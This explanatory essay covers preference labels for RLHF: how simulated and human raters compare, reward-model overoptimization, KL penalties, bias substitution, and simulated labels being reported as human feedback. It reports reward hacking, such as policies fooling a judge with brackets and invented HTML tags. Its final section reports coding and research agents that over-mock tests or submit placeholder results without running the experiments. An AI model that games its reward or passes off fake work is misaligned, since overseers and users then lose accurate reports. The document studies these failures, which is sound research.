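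When the team asked people to judge the trained models, the one trained on simulated labels with realistic noise did worse than those trained on human or GPT-4 labels. The model had a 44% win rate before any preference training. PPO raised this to 55% with human labels and to 50% with GPT-4 labels, but the win rate was 43% with labels from the noisy simulated crowd. The standard error on each figure is a little under two points, so the noisy labels produced no measurable improvement. The same group of crowdworkers supplied the human labels and judged the results, which may have helped the model trained on their labels.

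The flips do so much harm because they shrink the majority's lead. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, flipping a quarter of their labels reduces its share to 65%, so its lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 15. Detecting a lead half the size takes roughly four times as many labels. The noisy crowd supplied no more labels than GPT-4 did, so the reward model had much less information to learn from.

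In AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluation, PPO beats the starting model by ten points, but this gain didn't appear when people judged a model trained the same way. AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the improvements it reports.

Human and simulated raters also shared some questionable preferences. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%, and both favoured answers with lists. After preference training, the average answer grew from 278 characters to between 500 and 900, depending on the labels and the length of training. Longer answers weren't necessarily more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the model trained on human labels wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor, and the one trained on simulated labels invented ancient tribes that it said had lived there.

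### Where labels from models and people agree

The models AlpacaFarm used to simulate human raters are now several generations old. More recent studies suggest that how well a model's labels match people's depends heavily on the question asked.

Agreement is highest when all raters apply the same written rule. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers follow the same instructions. The recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and more often than the crowdworkers did. Models also disagreed more about texts that had divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague instruction improved agreement among people and between people and models.

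A rule helps in judging chatbots as well as in those yes-or-no classifications. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and six people decided whether responses broke a particular rule in a rubric. The model matched the people's labels 86.7% of the time and was about as consistent with them as they were with one another.

Agreement falls when the question is a matter of taste. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time on which argument was more persuasive, while a model matched the majority 72% of the time. That comparison favors the model, because a majority is easier to match than one other person. A fairer test replaced one person at a time with the model. In 84% of cases, the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the person it replaced.

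General preferences between chatbot answers are also hard for language models to predict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, scored 67% to 68% on a benchmark of real human preferences. Predicting one person's choices seems harder still. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model was given some of a buyer's earlier choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest correctly 61.6% of the time. According to the paper, this is too low to replace human evaluation.

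Developers can test whether a model is good enough for their own task. In Omar, Dror and colleagues' *AltRA-Test* (2026), a program repeatedly draws a sample of items with, for example, three human labels each. It replaces one label per item with the model's and measures how much agreement changes. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ the agreement after the replacement, the model passes when the data show with 95% confidence that

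$$R_m > R_h - c\,(1 - R_h)$$

The constant $c$ is normally 0.1, so the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people's agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.4 and the model may reduce agreement by up to 0.04. The permitted loss is smaller for larger panels. About 100 items are often enough.

The team tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of several prompts for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset, so a model's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

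This test suits developers who want to replace human labels, because a model that is more consistent than people can pass it. That makes it a poor test of a simulator, since a GPT-4 annotator with too little variation could pass easily and still hide overoptimization. Omar and colleagues compare their test with an older one that requires agreement to stay the same, and the older test would be a better starting point for choosing a simulated crowd.

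### Errors that more labels don't remove

Random errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but a consistent difference between the model's preferences and people's does not. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image generation. The model used as a rater tended to favour images with a coherent scene and a consistent style, while people cared more about whether an image looked like a real photograph, even when it missed some of the requested style. More labels from the same model would only train a policy to match that model's preferences more closely.

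Their solution uses human labels on some of the pairs to correct the model's labels on all of them. Suppose $z$ is 1 if a person chose the first image and 0 if not, and $g$ is the model's label for the same pair. Where there is no human label, training uses $g$. Where there is one, training uses

$$w = g + \frac{n}{n_h}(z - g)$$

where $n$ is the total number of pairs and $n_h$ the number with human labels. Imagine 100 pairs, each with one photographic and one stylised image, and human labels on 25 of them. The model chooses the photographic image in 40 of the 100 pairs. On the 25 that people also judged, the model chose it 10 times and people chose it 15 times. Each correction counts four times, so the five extra choices add 20 and bring the total from 40 to 60. That matches the 60% of human choices that went to photographic images.

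The correction works on average no matter how poor the model's labels are, as long as people judge a random sample of the pairs and the model hasn't already trained on their answers. If it has, it may reproduce those answers, leaving nothing to correct. In the experiments, this method nearly matched the results of training entirely on human labels while using a quarter as many.

A model's errors can be hard to see in data that another model labelled. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) prompted several open models to reproduce the labels in three datasets. People labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 supplied the judgements behind Nectar and UltraFeedback.

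| Judge | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | 71.2% | 89.9% |

The two stronger judges reproduced GPT-4's labels fairly well but did no better than chance on the human labels. Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can do on HH-RLHF, but it can't explain a score of 50%, because the simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues trained on Anthropic's comparisons predicted about 75% of held-out choices. The human labels therefore contained learnable patterns that these models didn't pick up through prompting. The models are small by current standards, so larger ones might do better.

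Galatolo and Beloucif also examined the models' internal activity on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with a wide range of backgrounds. Before preference training, preferred and rejected answers produced noticeably different activity. After training, the difference was much smaller or absent on PRISM, but it had grown on standard datasets. They concluded that models trained on mainstream preferences may be poor raters for other groups. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, this is a serious problem for anyone using AI feedback to serve such a group.

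Asking several models and keeping only unanimous labels removes some errors. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models that compared grammar corrections. Unanimous labels matched the human consensus on 24 of 31 pairs, and two-to-one majorities matched it on 11 of 19, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance. The filter also discards harder cases, since people reached a consensus on only 38% of the pairs that split the models, compared with 62% of the others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do. On a contested question such as what counts as hate speech, unanimous models may therefore hide real disagreement among people.

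### Combining human and model labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used people to guide the models' labelling. People labelled a small "gold" set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. A reward model was trained on the silver labels and tested on the gold ones. For each gold pair it got wrong, language models labelled up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, with related human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Automatic checks then filtered tens of millions more. Of the 40 million pairs in total, 14 million were discarded.

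The team tested each component on a single round. When language models alone filtered the new pairs, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Adding human-labelled examples to the prompt raised the score by another 0.9 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

The benefit of human labeling depended on the procedure raters followed. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a model's notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. The best human labels therefore came from raters who had a lot of help from models but had to make the final decision themselves.

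Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about a cent for helpfulness, or two cents for summaries. For $100, a developer could have 76 human examples or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness. (The human price is more than four times what Dubois and colleagues paid per comparison, so the real ratio may be smaller.)

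With three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. Human data did little at that price but kept improving the models as spending rose. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries.

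Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. On a $13,000 budget for summaries, Llama-3.1-8B won 59% of comparisons when trained on human data alone, 72% at best when trained on synthetic data, and between 52% and 56% when trained on mixtures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* worked better because it used human labels to correct and guide the models, whereas these mixtures put both kinds of example into the same training set.

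The synthetic and human data differ in more than their labels. A model also wrote the synthetic conversations and answers, while the human summary data date from 2020 and contain summaries by much older models. Training began by imitating the preferred answers, so better writing would have helped even if the labels were no better. A language model judged the results. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with each of two researchers between 66% and 78% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. That level of agreement is reasonable for a judge, but if the judge tends to pick the same answers as the model that labelled the synthetic data, it would favour the policies trained on those labels.

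## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward

A reward model will overrate some answers and underrate others, whoever supplies the labels it is trained on. These errors may hardly matter in a test on a fixed set of answers, because many of them cancel out. They matter more when the reward model is used to train a policy, because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, including those the model overrates.

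### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the best. The winner is probably a good answer, but it is probably overrated too, because a lucky error helps an answer reach the top. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the score is the answer's quality plus an unrelated error that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution:

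$$\text{expected quality above average} = \text{score above average} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better in quality. Higher scores still indicate better answers, so errors of this kind can't explain why quality would fall as scores rise.

Quality can fall because the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model was accurate. As training makes high-scoring answers more common, the policy starts writing answers it would almost never have written before. The reward model was trained on few answers like these, so it has to extrapolate. If it scores a new kind of answer too high, the policy writes more of it and the next update pushes further in the same direction, whereas the policy stops writing answers that are scored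 too low. Length is a typical example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy's answers will keep growing long after the extra text has stopped helping.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the reward model that best fits those answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's answers. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. This needs no new labels, and it improved the final policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot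 task. But it can only reweight pairs that people have already judged, so it can't help much with a kind of answer that appears in none of them.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some much harder than others against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same happened with ROUGE, an older automatic score based on overlapping words, but optimising for it stopped helping sooner and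 at a much lower quality.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracing this curve accurately with human raters would be expensive because every point needs many judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. This let them compare the proxy score, which the policy was trained to increase, with the gold score, which it was supposed to increase, at every stage.

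They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 16 samples this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 with 1,000 samples and 10 with 60,000.

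Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that these formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it still fit well.

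For reinforcement learning, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4. By about 55, all the improvement has gone, and after that the policy is worse than it was before training. The peak is quite flat, though. Anywhere between 4 and 16, the policy keeps at least 90% of the best possible gain, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. (The formula probably fails very close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

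Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of about 20. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy was not more prone to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

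However, KL divergence isn't a good way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 10 may be modest for reinforcement learning but extreme for best-of-n. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

The formula also suggests why it helps to keep collecting labels. In the example, one run to a distance of 4 gains 1.23. If the developer stopped after each unit of distance to train a new reward model on fresh labels, each of the four stages would gain 1, for a total of 4. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The team expected the calculation to fail if the stages became too short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes later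 work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

### KL penalties

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - c \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ give the answer's probability under the current and starting policies, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses $2.3c$ points.

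In the gold-model experiments, penalising the policy's distance from its starting point did little more than end training early. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. At a given distance, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, and later work gives some reason to think it did. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues periodically reset the penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead. For a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, this raised the win rate judged by a gold model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty they tried did as well. If only distance mattered, a weaker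 penalty should have had the same effect. The resets didn't help the strongest model in the comparison, which scored about 82% with or without them.

A penalty on distance also doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but doesn't correct the proxy. Some harmful changes also incur only a small penalty. If the starting policy already takes a certain shortcut in 10% of its answers, taking it every time produces a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3. *ARMOR* (2026) identifies this as one way the penalty fails, since a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the starting policy used them too. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this discourages every other change as well.

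Rare answers with enormous scores would be a more extreme problem. For example, the reward model might wrongly give 10,000 points to an answer that the starting policy writes once in a million times. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times would gain 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.006. The other 99.9% of its answers would be the same as before, so it would be no more useful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy like this always exists if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than exponentially. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, loosening the KL penalty can make the policy arbitrarily good, assuming quality has no upper limit.

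Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 ordinary model-written texts were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. A search for strange text with a high score found some, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So the catastrophic case doesn't look like a problem for reward models of this kind. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors are related to quality, and if so, the reassuring proof doesn't apply to these models. The decline in the gold-model experiments fits this, since it shouldn't have happened if the errors were light-tailed and unrelated to quality.

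Developers now disagree about whether to use a penalty. Some have dropped it when a program checks the answers, because it slows learning. In 2026, Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to test two kinds of reward. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that each model then solved.

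| Training method | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the penalty did not help one model and harmed the other. With the judge, training the larger model without the penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems, and the penalty prevented this. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

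Gradient regularisation, the team's own method, steers training away from places where a small change in the policy would change the reward sharply. The idea is that real quality tends to change gradually, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error. The method did best in all four columns and in a chatbot test. In that test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training data and judged the test, so a policy that had learned its quirks would still have done well. The paper acknowledges that the method has no sharp peak to avoid when the reward is wrong over a broad region, as with a steady preference for longer answers.

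### How much optimisation the data will support

Gao's formulas don't tell a developer how far to go with a given amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that does. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

Each part of the formula comes from a limit on how well anyone can choose. The best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement takes many more draws. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, which limits how good a choice they can support. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective, so it is limited in the same way.

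With 3,000 comparisons, log $M$ is about 8. Raising the KL budget from 4 to 8 would increase the achievable gain by 41%, but raising it from 8 to 16 would add nothing and risk overoptimization. A hundred times as many comparisons would increase the maximum achievable gain by only about 25%. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test the law, the team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. For each proxy, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score, then checked how that peak grew with $M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, the square root of log $M$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself.

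But log $M$ without the square root accounted for 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the difference wasn't statistically significant. With noisy labels, plain log $M$ fitted slightly better. The square root fitted clearly better for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns from more data diminish very quickly, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each additional prompt added 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets were also more varied, which may explain some of the improvement. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training policies by reinforcement learning, and it named policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

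Overoptimization also affects methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, using seven penalty strengths. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to reference summaries. The win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted them well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Policies with loose penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Overoptimization was worst in the smallest model, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

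This can happen without a reward model because comparisons only constrain the answers that appear in them. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. DPO then trains the policy to keep A and B equally likely relative to where they started, which it can do by writing each half the time or by hardly ever writing either. In the second case, it mostly writes answers that no rater has seen. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison and found that all three methods shifted a substantial amount of probability to sequences outside the data.

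### When the truth is itself a model

Most of these experiments use another model's score as the "truth", so their absolute numbers are unreliable. Gold and proxy models are both language models, often with similar training, so they may share mistakes. If both overrate confident nonsense, the gold score will keep rising after a person would have objected, and the experiment will put the peak too late. The gold model is also least reliable at high KL divergence because, like the proxy, it learned from ordinary answers, and by then the policy is writing unusual ones. These studies therefore don't show that training with human labels is safe up to a KL divergence of 7, or that 2,000 human comparisons are enough.

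The studies also do not show what happens when people disagree. Gao's labels never contradict the gold score. Aouad's noisy labels differ from the noise-free ones 33.6% of the time, but the program draws them from a single score for each answer, so the noise averages out as the data grow. Disagreement between two groups of people who want different things would not average out. The pattern of errors can also determine whether overoptimization appears, as AlpacaFarm shows.

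The labels may also fail to reflect what the raters want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the raters couldn't tell the difference on screen. A gold-model experiment can't reproduce this kind of failure, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition.

The rise and fall is much better supported, because the same pattern appeared in the 2020 study, where people judged the summaries. The benefits of larger reward models and more data are also likely to carry over. In that study, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Wherever the peak is, the proxy score doesn't show that the policy has passed it.

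### Faults in code and faults in a network

A badly chosen placeholder reward captures what people want much less well than a reward model trained on their choices, but its faults are easier to find. People can read the function and predict what a policy would learn from it, without training one. If a function rewards answers for being close to 20 tokens long, 20 tokens of gibberish would get the maximum reward. The old Hugging Face example that counted different characters would give its highest score to a list of every character.

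A reward model with 8 billion parameters can't be read in this way. Someone has to find its faults by testing it, or training the policy will expose them. For example, a developer trying to guess the maths judge's weaknesses in advance would probably not have thought of the brackets and HTML tags that fooled it.

A reward rule written in readable code can still have effects that its author didn't expect. Ackermann and colleagues used a rule that gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for the right format. Without regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter model concentrated on the format, which was easier, and ended up less accurate. On harder maths problems, a larger model kept improving slightly on the easiest fifth of the questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Nothing in the rule favours easy questions, so reading the code wouldn't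 have revealed this fault, which came from how the rule affected training.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a fault in a reward model can try to correct it, for example by subtracting points for length if the model favours long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting.

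| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had its intended effect on length, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Policies trained without the penalty stayed as confident and accurate as the original model, which shows that the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning in general.

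Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and attribute it to overlap between a reward model's biases. Hedging takes up space, so a policy under pressure to be brief drops its caveats, and reward models tend to give the resulting confident tone higher scores. This explains the rise in confidence well, but it seems less able to explain the whole fall in accuracy, which was much larger. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the correct answer. Either way, the correction made the policy worse at something the developer cared about but wasn't measuring.

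Ordinary overoptimization happens when a policy is trained too far against a fixed reward. Here the developer has changed the reward, and the damage can appear after a moderate amount of training. A KL penalty doesn't always prevent it, since these runs used one. Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length didn't stop overoptimization in DPO either. The correction changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still eventually fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

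The problem is also hard to detect with a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or removes something useful, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the corrected reward model and test answers fixed, yet the outcome ranges from success to harm. A developer therefore has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, or at least use it for best-of-n sampling, and then measure the other traits that might have changed.

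The team reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another taking its place. The team also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers to one set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. Best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so it is subject to this new bias, which the average across all answers did not show.

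## How simulated labels come to be treated as human preference data

Simulated labels do little harm when everyone who relies on a result knows they are simulated, but that knowledge is easy to lose. The training software does not record who or what chose each label, so readers have to find out from the text around the data, such as a variable name, a caption or an abstract.

### A thousandfold gain in "human feedback"

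In March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which reports needing far fewer preference labels. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in several ways. The standard way, offline RLHF, collects all comparisons using answers from the starting policy, trains a reward model on them and only then trains the policy. The team's own method updates both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict the winner of each possible pair, and the program requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. A small constant added to each training signal stops the policy from collapsing partway through training, a problem that occurred with earlier online methods.

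With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The team then fitted a curve to each method's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each method. The team extended the two curves and projected that its method would need a million comparisons to match offline RLHF with a billion.

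The projected 1,000-fold gain is much less certain than the tenfold gain. It assumes a billion comparisons for offline RLHF, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment, which had one for each training prompt. The projection also depends heavily on $b$. The matching increase for the new method is only 50-fold, from 20,000 comparisons to a million, which requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If it were only twice as large, the projected gain would be 500-fold.

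All these comparisons came from the simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The methods section states this clearly, but the abstract mentions only human feedback, and the caption of the main graph describes performance as a function of "the amount of human feedback". The literature review presents the work as the first systematic study of how performance scales with "the amount of human data". Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that 20,000 human judgements had been as effective as 200,000.

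The group's previous paper has the same problem. *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator, but its abstract on Google DeepMind's website describes gathering human feedback and doesn't mention the simulator. The problem comes partly from the field's vocabulary. "RLHF" now refers to a family of algorithms, and researchers keep using the term when no human gives feedback.

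### When the simulator marks its own work

The team also used the simulator to evaluate the results. For 1,000 new prompts, it compared the trained policy's answer with the starting policy's, and the win rate was the average probability it gave to the trained policy's answer. The team used the simulator's comparisons on another 1,000 prompts to choose settings and the best version of the offline policy. They developed the algorithms by trial and error on the same set-up.

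This evaluation is circular because the same simulator supplies the labels and the final scores, so a policy that learns the simulator's quirks still scores well. Testing on new prompts doesn't help, because the simulator has the same quirks there. A more efficient algorithm would learn the quirks sooner and therefore appear better. The 2026 scaling law has the same limitation, since one gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the answers.

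Circular evaluation is reasonable for some questions, such as how quickly an algorithm learns a rater's preferences, because that rater's judgments are the right measure of the result. All four algorithms in the study learned from the same simulator and used models of about the same size, so the tenfold gain is good evidence that frequent updates and well-chosen questions extract more information from this kind of simulated rater.

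The simulator draws its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models also assume, so their assumption about the rater is exactly right. People may not choose this way, and for them the assumption would be only roughly right. The simulator's large size doesn't remove this difference, because its choices still follow the formula.

The choice of questions could also matter more with people than with the simulator, which answers every pair equally easily. One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The program ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair of answers, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. That ranking is sensible, but people could reasonably disagree about which answer in the second pair is better. If the most informative pairs tend to be the ones people find hardest,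 human labels for them will be noisier and take longer to collect.

Collecting the labels from people would also be slow. At 64 comparisons per batch, 20,000 comparisons make 313 batches, and the program needs the answers to one batch before it can write the next. A simulator can answer each batch immediately, but a data vendor that returned one batch a day would take more than ten months.

The cheapest test with people would have raters compare answers from two existing policies, the one trained on 20,000 simulated labels and the offline one trained on 200,000. These two score equally in the simulator. If people also rated them equally, that would be evidence against a simulator quirk that favours one method. A full test would also use human labels for training. At the roughly $300 per thousand that Dubois and colleagues paid, the two datasets would cost about $66,000 together, which is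 affordable for a large developer. AlpacaFarm made both kinds of check, and its ranking of methods held up better than the size of its gains, which is a reason for caution about the size of the tenfold saving in labels.

A developer who took the abstract literally might buy 20,000 human labels, wrongly believing they would be as useful as 200,000. If the developer then evaluated the policy with a simulator similar to the paper's, the results might even look right.

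### Placeholders that nobody replaces

A placeholder reward can be mistaken for human judgement if it is left in the code. The old Hugging Face example had a comment calling its reward a dummy, but developers may drop such comments when they copy or summarise code. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, can also cause this mistake.

Programmers often test software with mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as databases. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million changes made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those made by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study didn't judge whether any particular mock was a mistake. But a test that uses a mock is informative only if the mock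 behaves like the real component in the ways that matter to the test. One example in the paper is a "DummyModel" that returns whatever it receives, which can help test whether files download correctly but not whether a model gives good answers.

Research agents sometimes produce a substitute for an experiment instead of running it. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) tested agents on 461 tasks based on published AI experiments, and its scoring included a monitor for fake, hard-coded or placeholder data. Some agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment. Mock implementations could also run without errors, which inflated the scores for working code.

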